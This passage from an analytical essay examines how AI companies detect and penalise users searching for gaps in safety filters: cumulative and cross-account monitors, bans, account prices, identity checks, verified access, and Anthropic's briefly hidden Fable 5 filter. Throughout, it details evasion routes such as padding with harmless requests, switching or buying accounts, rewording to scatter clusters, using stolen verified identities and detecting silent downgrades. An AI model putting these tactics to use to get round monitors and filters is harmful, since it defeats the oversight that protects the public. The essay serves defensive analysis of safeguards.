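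The log-odds of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the new total is negative, the test sets it to zero.

In the invented example below, the baseline for harmless conversations corresponds to a score of 5%, the filter blocks any request that scores above 50%, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 7. The points are rounded.

| Request | Risk score | Points | Running total |
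|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2% | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 20% | +1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 30% | +2.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 20% | +1.6 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 30% | +2.1 | 8.1 |

The filter allows all six requests, but the sixth sets off the alarm. A typical user's points average about zero, so their total usually stays low.

Because the total can't go below zero, a searcher can't offset a later search by sending harmless requests first. Harmless requests during the search do help, because two that each score 2% lower the total by more than one scoring 20% raises it. A searcher can hide this way, but only by sending about three times as many requests, which matters if there is a rate limit. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions each score 20% would falsely set off the alarm at the fifth one.

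*SafeDream* cites a proof that the cumulative sum detects a change as quickly as possible for a given false alarm rate. The proof assumes the scores follow known patterns before and after the change, but an attacker can alter the pattern.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), which tested a monitor over eleven messages, points out that harmless sessions have more chances to cross the threshold as the series gets longer. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in eleven checks would be about 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore measures the share of harmless conversations that a monitor flags at any point, which is more relevant to a penalty than the error rate of a single check.

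### Monitors that follow one user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a user's history helps reveal biology tasks split across several requests. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A classifier they had trained on similar attacks, judging one request at a time, scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.76 on split-up tasks.

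They then simulated users who had each sent 10 to 400 requests. The monitor kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each user, and a language model judged them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Keeping the most recent requests instead worked badly when attackers added harmless ones, because these pushed the harmful requests out of the record. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoided that problem, but large numbers of harmless requests still caused many more false positives.

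Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, introduced a monitor that checks a series of requests as they arrive. They also released a set of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts, and found that mixing in unrelated requests made the tasks harder to recognise. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned these tasks into conversations with an AI agent and added another kind of attack, for a total of about 6,200 conversations.

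Pramod and colleagues tested 17 versions of monitors. Those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on the split-up tasks, but every version was poor at identifying when the harm occurred. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An earlier alarm interrupts harmless work, while a later one can still justify a ban but comes after the attacker has the result.

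Isak and Dressman tested monitors on tasks that an attacker had spread over separate conversations. Their system, Magnet, relies on experts to list the components of each kind of attack, such as a fake login page and an email to go with it. A language model checks which components the AI has supplied in each conversation, and Magnet combines the results for each user. It raises an alarm when a user has collected enough components. Harmless conversations and repeated components don't change the total, so an attacker can't use filler to cancel earlier evidence. However, Magnet can't recognise an attack that the experts haven't listed.

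In 336 test scenarios, judging each conversation separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet found 75.0%. The reported scores imply that 168 of the scenarios were harmless and that Magnet wrongly flagged six of them (3.6%).

Attackers are much rarer among real users. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 users are attackers. At the same rates, Magnet would catch 75 of them and flag about 3,600 honest users, so only about 2% of the flagged users would be attackers. A monitor with this error rate could help a company decide whom to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

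### Monitors that compare accounts

A monitor that follows one user misses a search spread over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for attacks across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with others of similar meaning, whoever sent them. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

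Only a small share of requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic experiences almost no extra delay.

Researchers tested a new monitor by hiding simulated cyberattacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. It caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for the best standard monitor at the same false positive rate. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it. When harmless conversations outnumbered attacks by only ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, at a somewhat higher false positive rate. Its advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and a large AI company has far more harmless traffic than either test.

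The false positive rate in the larger test was 1.47%, or about 400 interrupted conversations out of 27,200. That is roughly 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifier flagged real traffic, though that rate is a share of exchanges rather than conversations, and the two filters have different purposes.

In a separate exercise, six people tried for two months to get past the monitor while seeing its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The most relevant result for filter searches was that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks as well as split-up tasks, because the attackers reused variations of the same wording after switching IDs. It flagged their requests more often as related activity built up across conversations.

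In the exercise, attackers could also delay detection by changing their vocabulary, which scattered related requests over several clusters. Ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but they acknowledge that a careful enough attacker can still hide evidence.

### What the company has to store

Disk space for these records is cheap. In 2019, Chen and colleagues estimated that storing encoded pictures from a user who constantly sent the maximum number of queries would cost at most 14 cents a month. Privacy is a bigger concern, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, legal problems and unpublished work. Chen and colleagues warned that keeping queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks.

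Some methods need much less information than others. The cumulative sum needs only one number per account, and Magnet could work with a list of which components a user has collected. The monitor that judges a user's 30 most suspicious requests has to keep the text of those requests. Comparing accounts requires a company to keep embeddings and suspicious conversations from many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Embeddings are also less private than Blacklight's hashes, because they are designed to preserve meaning.

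Keeping less of a user's history makes mistakes harder to correct. If a monitor stores only a running total, such as 8.1, an employee reviewing the case can't tell whether the user was a toxicologist or a poisoner. Deleting the conversations protects honest users' privacy but also removes evidence that could clear them.

Some business customers have no-retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't keep their conversations after processing them. The company can still filter each request as it arrives and, depending on the contract, may be able to keep a count of flags or a running total. But it can't reread earlier requests once a pattern looks suspicious. It could ask these businesses to monitor their own users, or offer such contracts only to customers it has checked. Without such safeguards, a searcher who gained access to one of these accounts would face a filter with little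 or no record of their earlier requests.

### Searches spread over accounts and companies

Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one user ID, and they acknowledge that using several would be a simple way around Magnet. Brown and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption but note that an attacker who switches accounts has to set up each one and may need new payment details or proof of identity. Frequent switching may also create an unusual pattern.

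Account records have helped detect at least one real attack. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. It did not say how the attackers had divided their work between identities, so the case doesn't show how well a company can link accounts deliberately kept separate.

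Linking accounts can also harm bystanders. Students in a dormitory may share an internet address, and colleagues may share a company card. If the AI company treats each group as one person, a few false positives per member can together look like a search for gaps in the filter.

No company can see the requests that a person sends to its competitors. Isak and Dressman point out that an attacker could send each part of a harmful task to whichever company's model is least likely to recognise it. A search for filter gaps is harder to divide, because each filter has its own boundary and only queries to that filter reveal exactly where it lies. But a searcher could practise on another company's filter first, much as in a transfer attack, and the target company would then have only a few requests to compare.

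## OpenAI's account penalties: warnings, bans and the price of a new account

Once a company notices someone searching for filter gaps, it can act against their accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its penalties, which escalate from a warning to deactivation. The searcher can start over by opening or buying a new account.

### From a warning to deactivation

According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, users can get a warning for producing harmful content, for trying to get around the safety filters, or for "excessive or abnormal usage patterns". A program that sends thousands of near-copies of a harmful request could receive a warning on all three grounds.

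A warning doesn't restrict the user's account. OpenAI describes it as a chance to change course and says that further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Users can appeal a warning, so someone warned by mistake doesn't have to wait for a ban before objecting.

OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts lists repeated violations despite warnings as one reason for losing an account. Others include getting around access restrictions, sharing API keys inappropriately and failing to complete an identity check. Neither page gives the number of warnings or flags that leads to deactivation.

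### Penalties short of a ban

OpenAI gives more detail in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, the company explains that an account that reaches a set level of cybersecurity risk may go to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then:

- monitor the account more closely;
- block more of its requests;
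- ask the user to apply for a programme for verified security workers;
- cut off the model's most advanced cyber capabilities;
- suspend or ban the account.

In April this covered only cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, extended it to biological and chemical risks. The card also gave examples of behaviour that can count against an account, including repeatedly trying to chain exploits (combine several software flaws into one attack) and repeatedly asking for practical biological help that violates OpenAI's policy. The September card for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, uses almost the same wording.

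OpenAI combines several signals about an account rather than just counting strikes. It can penalize dual-use requests, which have both harmful and legitimate uses, if it sees malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. The thresholds also vary between products and change over time. As with random strike limits, this means that neither people searching for gaps nor honest users can tell how close they are to a penalty.

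According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model has a second, more cautious decision boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and on those accounts it refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer. This can mislead someone searching for gaps in the filter, because refusals on a restricted account show where the stricter boundary lies, not where the boundary lies for everyone else. An honest user who is restricted by mistake can still use the account for ordinary work, so the mistake does less harm than a ban would.

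OpenAI also sometimes moves the refusal boundary for all users, which makes some of a searcher's earlier results out of date. It reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because this would also affect harmless work, OpenAI let users easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI published its newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in a review of it, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries again after the new models resisted jailbreaks less well.

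Like Anthropic, OpenAI lets a business identify the customer behind each request, so that a penalty can apply to that customer alone. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. To address this, it gives verified users a separate way to access the more sensitive capabilities.

### Rate limits and penalties for flags

According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, rate limits cap both requests and tokens, and the caps depend on the account's usage tier. They apply to every request, whether or not the filter flags it. A busy translation service can therefore reach its limit without triggering the filter, while someone who asks for one dangerous recipe a day will not reach theirs.

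A rate limit has little effect on a searcher who loses accounts quickly. If the filter flags half of an account's requests and the company bans the account at the tenth flag, the account lasts about 20 requests, so a cap of 1,000 requests a day would make no difference. If the searcher learns to send requests that the filter flags only 1% of the time, each account lasts about 1,000 requests, a full day's allowance.

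The cap therefore matters most against careful searchers, who trigger few flags and would otherwise get the most use out of each account. It is more effective if new accounts start with a low cap that rises as they build a record, because a searcher who replaces a banned account then loses speed as well as money.

### What bans would add to a long search

The earlier example based on the UK AI Security Institute's search, with 660,000 queries costing $330, assumed a ban after every 100 flags. If the company instead banned each account after 10 flags, and the filter still flagged half of the queries, the search would trigger 330,000 flags and use up 33,000 accounts.

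The table shows what those accounts would cost at four assumed prices. The last column is for a searcher who sends the same number of queries but triggers a tenth as many flags.

| Price per account | 330,000 flags (33,000 accounts) | 33,000 flags (3,300 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $3,300 | $330 |
| $1 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| $5 | $165,000 | $16,500 |
| $20 | $660,000 | $66,000 |

At $1 per account, replacing banned accounts costs 100 times the original query bill. At $20, it costs 2,000 times that bill, which is probably enough to stop most individuals but not a government or a rich criminal group.

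When an account costs $1 and lasts for ten flags, each flag costs 10 cents, or 200 times as much as a query. Cutting the number of flags by 90% would save $29,700, enough for about 59 million extra queries.

The flag rate and the ban at ten flags are invented, and the example assumes that the company acts immediately. If a program sends one request a second and the company takes an hour to review an account after its tenth flag, each account can send about 3,600 requests before the ban. The search would then need fewer than 200 accounts. A company can avoid this by pausing suspicious accounts until someone reviews them, though honest users whose accounts are paused would also have to wait.

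The example also assumes the company treats every account separately. If it notices that 500 accounts are sending variations of the same request, it can ban them all before most reach ten flags. The searcher would then pay for many more accounts per query. Buying tens of thousands of accounts could also push up their price.

Queries may cost more than they did in the institute's search. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives prices of $2 per million input tokens for Sol and $8 for Astra. If each request had 412 tokens, like the sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation, 660,000 requests would cost about $540 on Sol or $2,200 on Astra, before any charge for answers. Replacing 33,000 accounts at $1 each would still cost much more than the queries.

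As before, bans add much less to the cost of a skilled person's search. The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. At 81 attempts an hour, under the same assumptions, they would lose about 24 accounts. The accounts would cost $24 at $1 each or $480 at $20 each, and the experts' time would cost $300 at $50 an hour.

The institute also found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, often within hours, but it could see the exact policy wording and the classifier's labels as it worked. An outsider without that information would probably need more attempts and more accounts. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks before launch.

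A limit of ten flags could penalize honest biologists. In a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the protected version of GPT-6 Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every refusal counted as a flag, a biologist who asked ten such questions each working day would reach the limit in about a month with Astra and 20 weeks with Sol. The test questions may be more sensitive than most biologists' everyday work, but the comparison shows that a company may also need to raise its flag limit or let old flags expire when it makes its filter stricter.

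### What sellers charge for an account

Many websites ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone, which stops one person from opening thousands of accounts with a single number. Sellers get around this by renting out numbers just long enough to receive the code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the price of this service for hundreds of platforms. It is often well under a dollar for a British or American number, but can be several dollars for a Japanese one.

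These prices cover only passing a phone check, and a ready-made account with an AI company may cost more. But they suggest that if a phone check is the only barrier, a searcher's costs fall near the top of the table, where 33,000 accounts cost between $3,300 and $33,000. A company could raise the cost by rejecting numbers from the cheapest sources, but it would also turn away honest people who use those phone networks.

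Requiring payment in advance can raise the cost further. An account that sends only 20 queries at the institute's price uses one cent of service before it is banned. If every new account had to buy $5 of credit and lost the unused part when banned, the 33,000 accounts would cost about $165,000 more. An honest customer would eventually use the credit and lose nothing, unless the company banned them by mistake.

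However, a searcher who uses stolen cards passes the cost to the cards' owners. Payment checks also don't apply to free accounts. A company can limit its free chatbot to weaker models, so that searching it for gaps reveals less about the filter on the strongest model.

### Anthropic's identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was introducing a stronger check, identity verification, for some uses of Claude. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of the company's help page, shows that users may have to prove their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks on the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons.

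The user has to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. The check usually takes less than five minutes. At five minutes each, 33,000 checks would take 2,750 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At $50 an hour, this would add about $4 to the cost of each account.

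Needing a different identity document for each account matters more than the time verification takes. If a company allowed each person only one account and checked new applicants against its banned users, 33,000 accounts would require 33,000 people's identities. A banned searcher could no longer return by renting another phone number and would have to steal identities, forge documents or pay other people to verify accounts.

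Anthropic's help page does not mention a check against banned users. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, which may or may not allow such a comparison. Without a check, a banned person could show the same passport again and return after little more than five minutes' work. Anthropic may still ban a verified account for repeated violations, underage use or signing up from an unsupported country.

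### The case for linking risky capabilities to identity

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed argument for using identity to make bans work. Greenblatt assumes that companies may never build a filter that resists every jailbreak, so the proposed system, designed for biology, relies on catching a dangerous user at least once before they have learned enough to cause a catastrophe.

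The company would first remove sensitive biology from the training data of its main model. People who needed biology help would use a separate model, which might cost five times as much and would require identification such as a passport. Several different AI monitors would check the requests and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and refer them to the FBI. It would also ban people for trying to jailbreak the model.

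In Greenblatt's example, an attacker needs answers to 100 harmful queries, and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so 99.4% of the time the company catches the attacker before they finish. To achieve this, human experts have to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries. Reviewing a harmless query takes some of an expert's time, but the user doesn't automatically lose their account.

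The result depends on a banned attacker being unable to return. Monitors with a 5% detection rate catch about five of every 100 queries. An attacker who can replace each banned account for $1 loses about five accounts, spends about $5 and still collects all the answers. With a reliable identity check, the first detection ends that person's access, and the authorities know whom to investigate.

A large number of attackers would still be a problem. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection, about one would succeed on average. Greenblatt suggests that if more than three FBI investigations were open at once, the company should shut down the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable.

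Greenblatt considers cybercrime a different kind of risk because thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI mostly adds to it by making their work cheaper. Under his assumptions, a company could keep the damage below $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 criminal queries through. Checking the identity of everyone who uses the main model might be impractical, and without such checks the company might not be able to ban people effectively. It could instead estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks if the damage became too large.

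Later work has used identity to decide what a model will do for each user, as well as to make bans last. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting each answer into a risk category and then checking whether the user has the right credentials for that category. If a virologist and an anonymous user asked the same question, only the virologist would get the full answer. A jailbreak that disguised the request's purpose would not supply the missing credentials, but it could still fool the classifier that chooses the category.

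*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes something similar for biology, arguing that filters can't reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would compare the model's output with known dangerous sequences, and a monitor would look for behaviour that didn't fit a scientist's stated research. The proposal borrows from the "know your customer" rules banks use against money laundering.

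### What OpenAI gives verified users

OpenAI already runs programmes that let members get help the filter would otherwise block. Its biology programme is for vetted organisations, while its cybersecurity programme also accepts individuals who verify their identity. OpenAI still monitors members and refuses the most dangerous requests.

The difference in access can be very large. The figures show how often GPT-6 Astra completed each kind of task when OpenAI tested it with ordinary safeguards and with those for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for defensive security work.

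| Task | Ordinary safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could use a software flaw, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. In a separate test of other advanced cyber requests, the model fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so the programme leaves some safeguards on.

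Verified access may reduce the conflict between stopping searches for gaps in the filter and protecting honest users. If most people with a good reason to ask dangerous-looking questions have verified accounts, a stricter public filter would block fewer of them. Flags on unverified accounts also become stronger evidence of a search for gaps, because honest experts trigger fewer of them.

### Privacy and exclusion

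Identity checks create a privacy risk because they connect a person's real name with what they ask a chatbot. Anthropic reduces this risk by having a separate company, Persona, hold the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. It also says it won't use them to train models.

The conversations still aren't anonymous. In Greenblatt's system, human experts read suspicious requests and may report the sender to the police, so monitoring works partly because the company can identify people. Greenblatt acknowledges that privacy concerns could prevent a company from applying this system to its main model, and suggests telling users not to expect privacy when they use powerful models. Checking identities only for a separate biology model would affect far fewer people.

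Some honest people can't pass the checks. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, which may be all a refugee has, or digital IDs, which may be all someone has in a country that issues them. When an institution has to vouch for its researchers, independent scientists and students at small colleges may have no one to vouch for them. OpenAI accepts individual security researchers but is restricting access from places it considers high risk, where honest defenders may have few alternatives.

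The strongest capabilities may be even harder to get. Ahead of GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work to a group of testers first and extend it through Daybreak Blue later. The testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether it had left out someone with an equally good claim to access.

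### Stolen and borrowed identities

An attacker can avoid an identity check by taking over an account that has already passed one. Verified accounts are more worth stealing when they give more access. Someone with ordinary access who asked GPT-6 Astra to write a proof-of-concept exploit would succeed about once in 40 tries. With a stolen Daybreak Blue account, they would succeed about nine times in ten, so they might not need to search for filter gaps.

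In its September card, OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Individual members must turn on stronger login protection to use Daybreak Blue; otherwise they get only standard access. OpenAI also continues to monitor verified users, which may reveal a change in how an account is used.

Stronger login protection won't stop members from lending out their accounts or misusing them. An institution that vouches for hundreds of researchers may also miss one with bad intentions. The threat of prosecution may deter some of these people more than losing an account would, because they have given their real names. But if someone used a stolen identity, investigators may first find the person it was stolen from.

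### When a few answers are enough

Even a perfect identity check can limit only an attacker's attempts on the company's own model. Attackers can still practise on openly available models without risking an account, as they do in a transfer attack.

As models become more capable, attackers may also need fewer successful queries to cause serious harm. OpenAI is currently less concerned about a single answer to a biology question getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow down attackers who use its ordinary products. Greenblatt makes a similar assumption but acknowledges that an AI might provide dangerous ideas within one to 30 queries.

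The table below keeps Greenblatt's 5% chance of catching each query and varies the number of queries the attacker needs. The last column shows what the chance of catching each query would have to be to keep the overall chance of detection at 99.4%. The calculation assumes, as he does, that each query has the same independent chance of being caught.

| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per query | Detection rate per query needed for 99.4% overall |
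|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 82% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |

In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. These rates are far above 5%, but the examples came from a fixed collection. The monitors might catch a much smaller share of queries from an attacker with a working jailbreak, and if they miss one query, they may also miss similar ones.

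If an attacker needs only one answer, banning them after they receive it does not prevent the harm, however expensive a new account is. The company would have to block that answer with its filter, or check who is asking before making the capability available.

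## Claude Fable 5: whether users should be told that a filter acted

Bans, fees and identity checks make a refusal worse for the sender. A company can also try to make refusals less informative by not telling the sender that the filter acted. A searcher who can't tell which queries the filter flagged doesn't know which wordings to build on. Anthropic took this approach in June 2026 with one category of requests to Claude Fable 5, and dropped it a day after the launch.

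### The launch and the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra filters. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners because it is so good at exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's extra filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

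The 319-page system card disclosed a different kind of filter on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them or on the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The possible methods Anthropic listed were changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations as it ran, and adding a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the filter to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

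*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a silent switch to a less capable model. But according to the original system card, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests.

The backlash began within hours. Some critics objected to the secrecy, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

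Anthropic addressed only the first complaint. Late on Wednesday, June 10, it apologised and said that flagged AI-development requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in the other categories. In its apps, a notice now names the model that answered. The API, which lets developers' software use Claude, by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

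### Anthropic's reason for hiding the filter

Anthropic's explanation for hiding the filter, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, concerned users retrying blocked requests. Anthropic said that "visible safeguards can be probed," so they have to be robust, and making them robust takes time. It said a hidden filter can target a narrower set of requests, which allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

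The argument for hiding the filter is more reasonable than the reaction to it might suggest. If people can see where a filter's boundary is, the company has to block many requests near the dangerous ones so that a slightly reworded dangerous request doesn't get through, and these extra blocks affect honest users. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Anthropic was choosing between a hidden filter that affected few people and a visible one that would probably affect more.

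### How much a silent filter slows a search

Suppose again that a searcher wants to find the boundary on a scale of 1,000 steps. With visible refusals, halving the range takes ten queries. With a silent filter, the searcher has to guess from each answer whether the filter acted. If each guess is right with probability *p*, a standard formula from information theory gives the information in it, as a fraction of what a visible refusal reveals:

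information per query = 1 + *p* × log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Dividing ten by this fraction gives a rough minimum for the length of the search.

| How often the searcher guesses right | Information per query | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (visible refusals) | 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 53% | about 19 |
| 75% | 19% | about 53 |
| 60% | 3% | about 340 |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

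Not telling users that a filter acted is a strong defence if a searcher can guess whether it acted only slightly better than chance, but a weak one if the searcher guesses correctly 90% of the time.

Hiding the filter's action from users could also hinder automated searches. The UK AI Security Institute's program needed only a record of whether the filter blocked each request. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a US national security think tank, explains that the program turns the share of prompts that get through into a score and tries to raise it. Without visible blocks, a program would need another way to grade hundreds of thousands of answers, and grading errors would slow the search further.

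### When the answer gives the filter away

Results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) allow a rough estimate of how well someone could detect a secret switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. In one test, the models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If Anthropic secretly sent half of such requests to Opus, a searcher who assumed that every working exploit came from the stronger model and every failure from the weaker one would be right about 90% of the time. Secrecy would then lengthen the ten-query search to only about 19 queries.

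In another test, the models had to reproduce known software flaws from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. A searcher using the same rule to detect a secret switch to Opus 4.8 would be right only 53% of the time, but the switch would also withhold very little, since Opus 4.8 does the task almost as well. When the sender can test the answers, a hidden downgrade that withholds a lot is easy to notice.

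An exploit can often be tested within minutes, but many other answers are harder to check. Testing a biology protocol takes a laboratory, and testing advice on training a large model may take days on expensive chips. The June filter covered this last kind of work, so the fact that it had acted was more likely to stay secret. Even so, a well-funded AI company could compare Fable's answers with results it already had.

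Secretly switching a request from Fable 5 to Opus can leave other clues. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when a request falls back before any output, the wait for the first words includes the declined attempt. Anthropic also bills each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it, so a switch would show up on the bill unless customers paid Fable prices for Opus answers. Weakening Fable 5 itself could avoid the billing clue and perhaps the delay.

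### What honest users lose

An answer that is hard for an attacker to check is also hard for an honest user to check. A researcher might ask for code to test a new training method, get a deliberately weakened version, see the method fail and abandon a good idea. According to *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv objected that the researcher can't tell whether the idea, the implementation or the provider was at fault.

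Hidden weakening also harms people whose answers are unaffected. Researchers who evaluate a model need to know that its answers reflect its full ability, and critics cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* worried that hidden weakening would prevent academics from doing such evaluations. Anyone working near the restricted subject would also have reason to doubt a disappointing answer, even if the filter had never acted.

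Users who see a notice can switch to another model, reword the request or complain. Without one, they can do none of this, and a right to appeal is of little use to them because they don't know that a decision was made. They would presumably also pay full price for the worse answer.

The policy could also have affected far more than 0.03% of a particular user's requests. If all the weakened requests had come from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations had average traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their requests. The share would have been smaller for heavy users, but weakening would still not have been rare for a laboratory in this group.

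Suppose a researcher spends eight hours looking for a fault in sound work after a hidden filter's false positive, but only five minutes sending the request to another model after a visible filter's. The visible filter could then make 96 times as many mistakes before it wasted more of honest users' time in total. Its advantage is smaller if the other model can't do the work, because the user then also goes without an answer.

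Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made a similar distinction in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters frustrating but "intellectually consistent", and thought the hidden filter was the damaging part.

### From hiding the signal to charging for it

On June 2, a week before the launch, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for refusals that came before any output, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes. Once Anthropic made the AI-development filter visible, API users could therefore learn for free that the filter had flagged a request and why. They could do so until September, when Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals.

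If Anthropic was right that AI development was by then a category with few false positives, a visible filter for it became fairly precise in a little over three months. Secrecy may therefore have allowed an earlier launch without being the only way to keep false positives low.

A visible fallback can still limit what a sender learns from retrying. When developers choose automatic fallback, Anthropic generally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. The stated purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would predictably decline, but the sender also learns nothing new about Fable's filter from these requests. Honest users get the weaker model too, even if their next question is harmless.

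### The safety margin

Anthropic's other way of making a search for gaps less rewarding works even when users can see refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

Suppose that real danger begins at step 700 on the scale of 1,000 steps. One filter blocks everything above step 650, and a more cautious one blocks everything above step 500. A searcher finds a wording that makes any request look 100 steps safer than it is. The wording gets requests up to step 750 past the first filter, including some dangerous ones, but only harmless requests, up to step 600, past the second.

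The margin reduces what the searcher gains by crossing the boundary, but it doesn't make the boundary harder to find, since repeatedly halving the range takes ten queries with either filter. The drawback is that the second filter blocks every honest request between steps 500 and 650 that the first would have allowed.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
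- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or testing a client's defences by breaking in. Anthropic blocks these too, until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find. The filter allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
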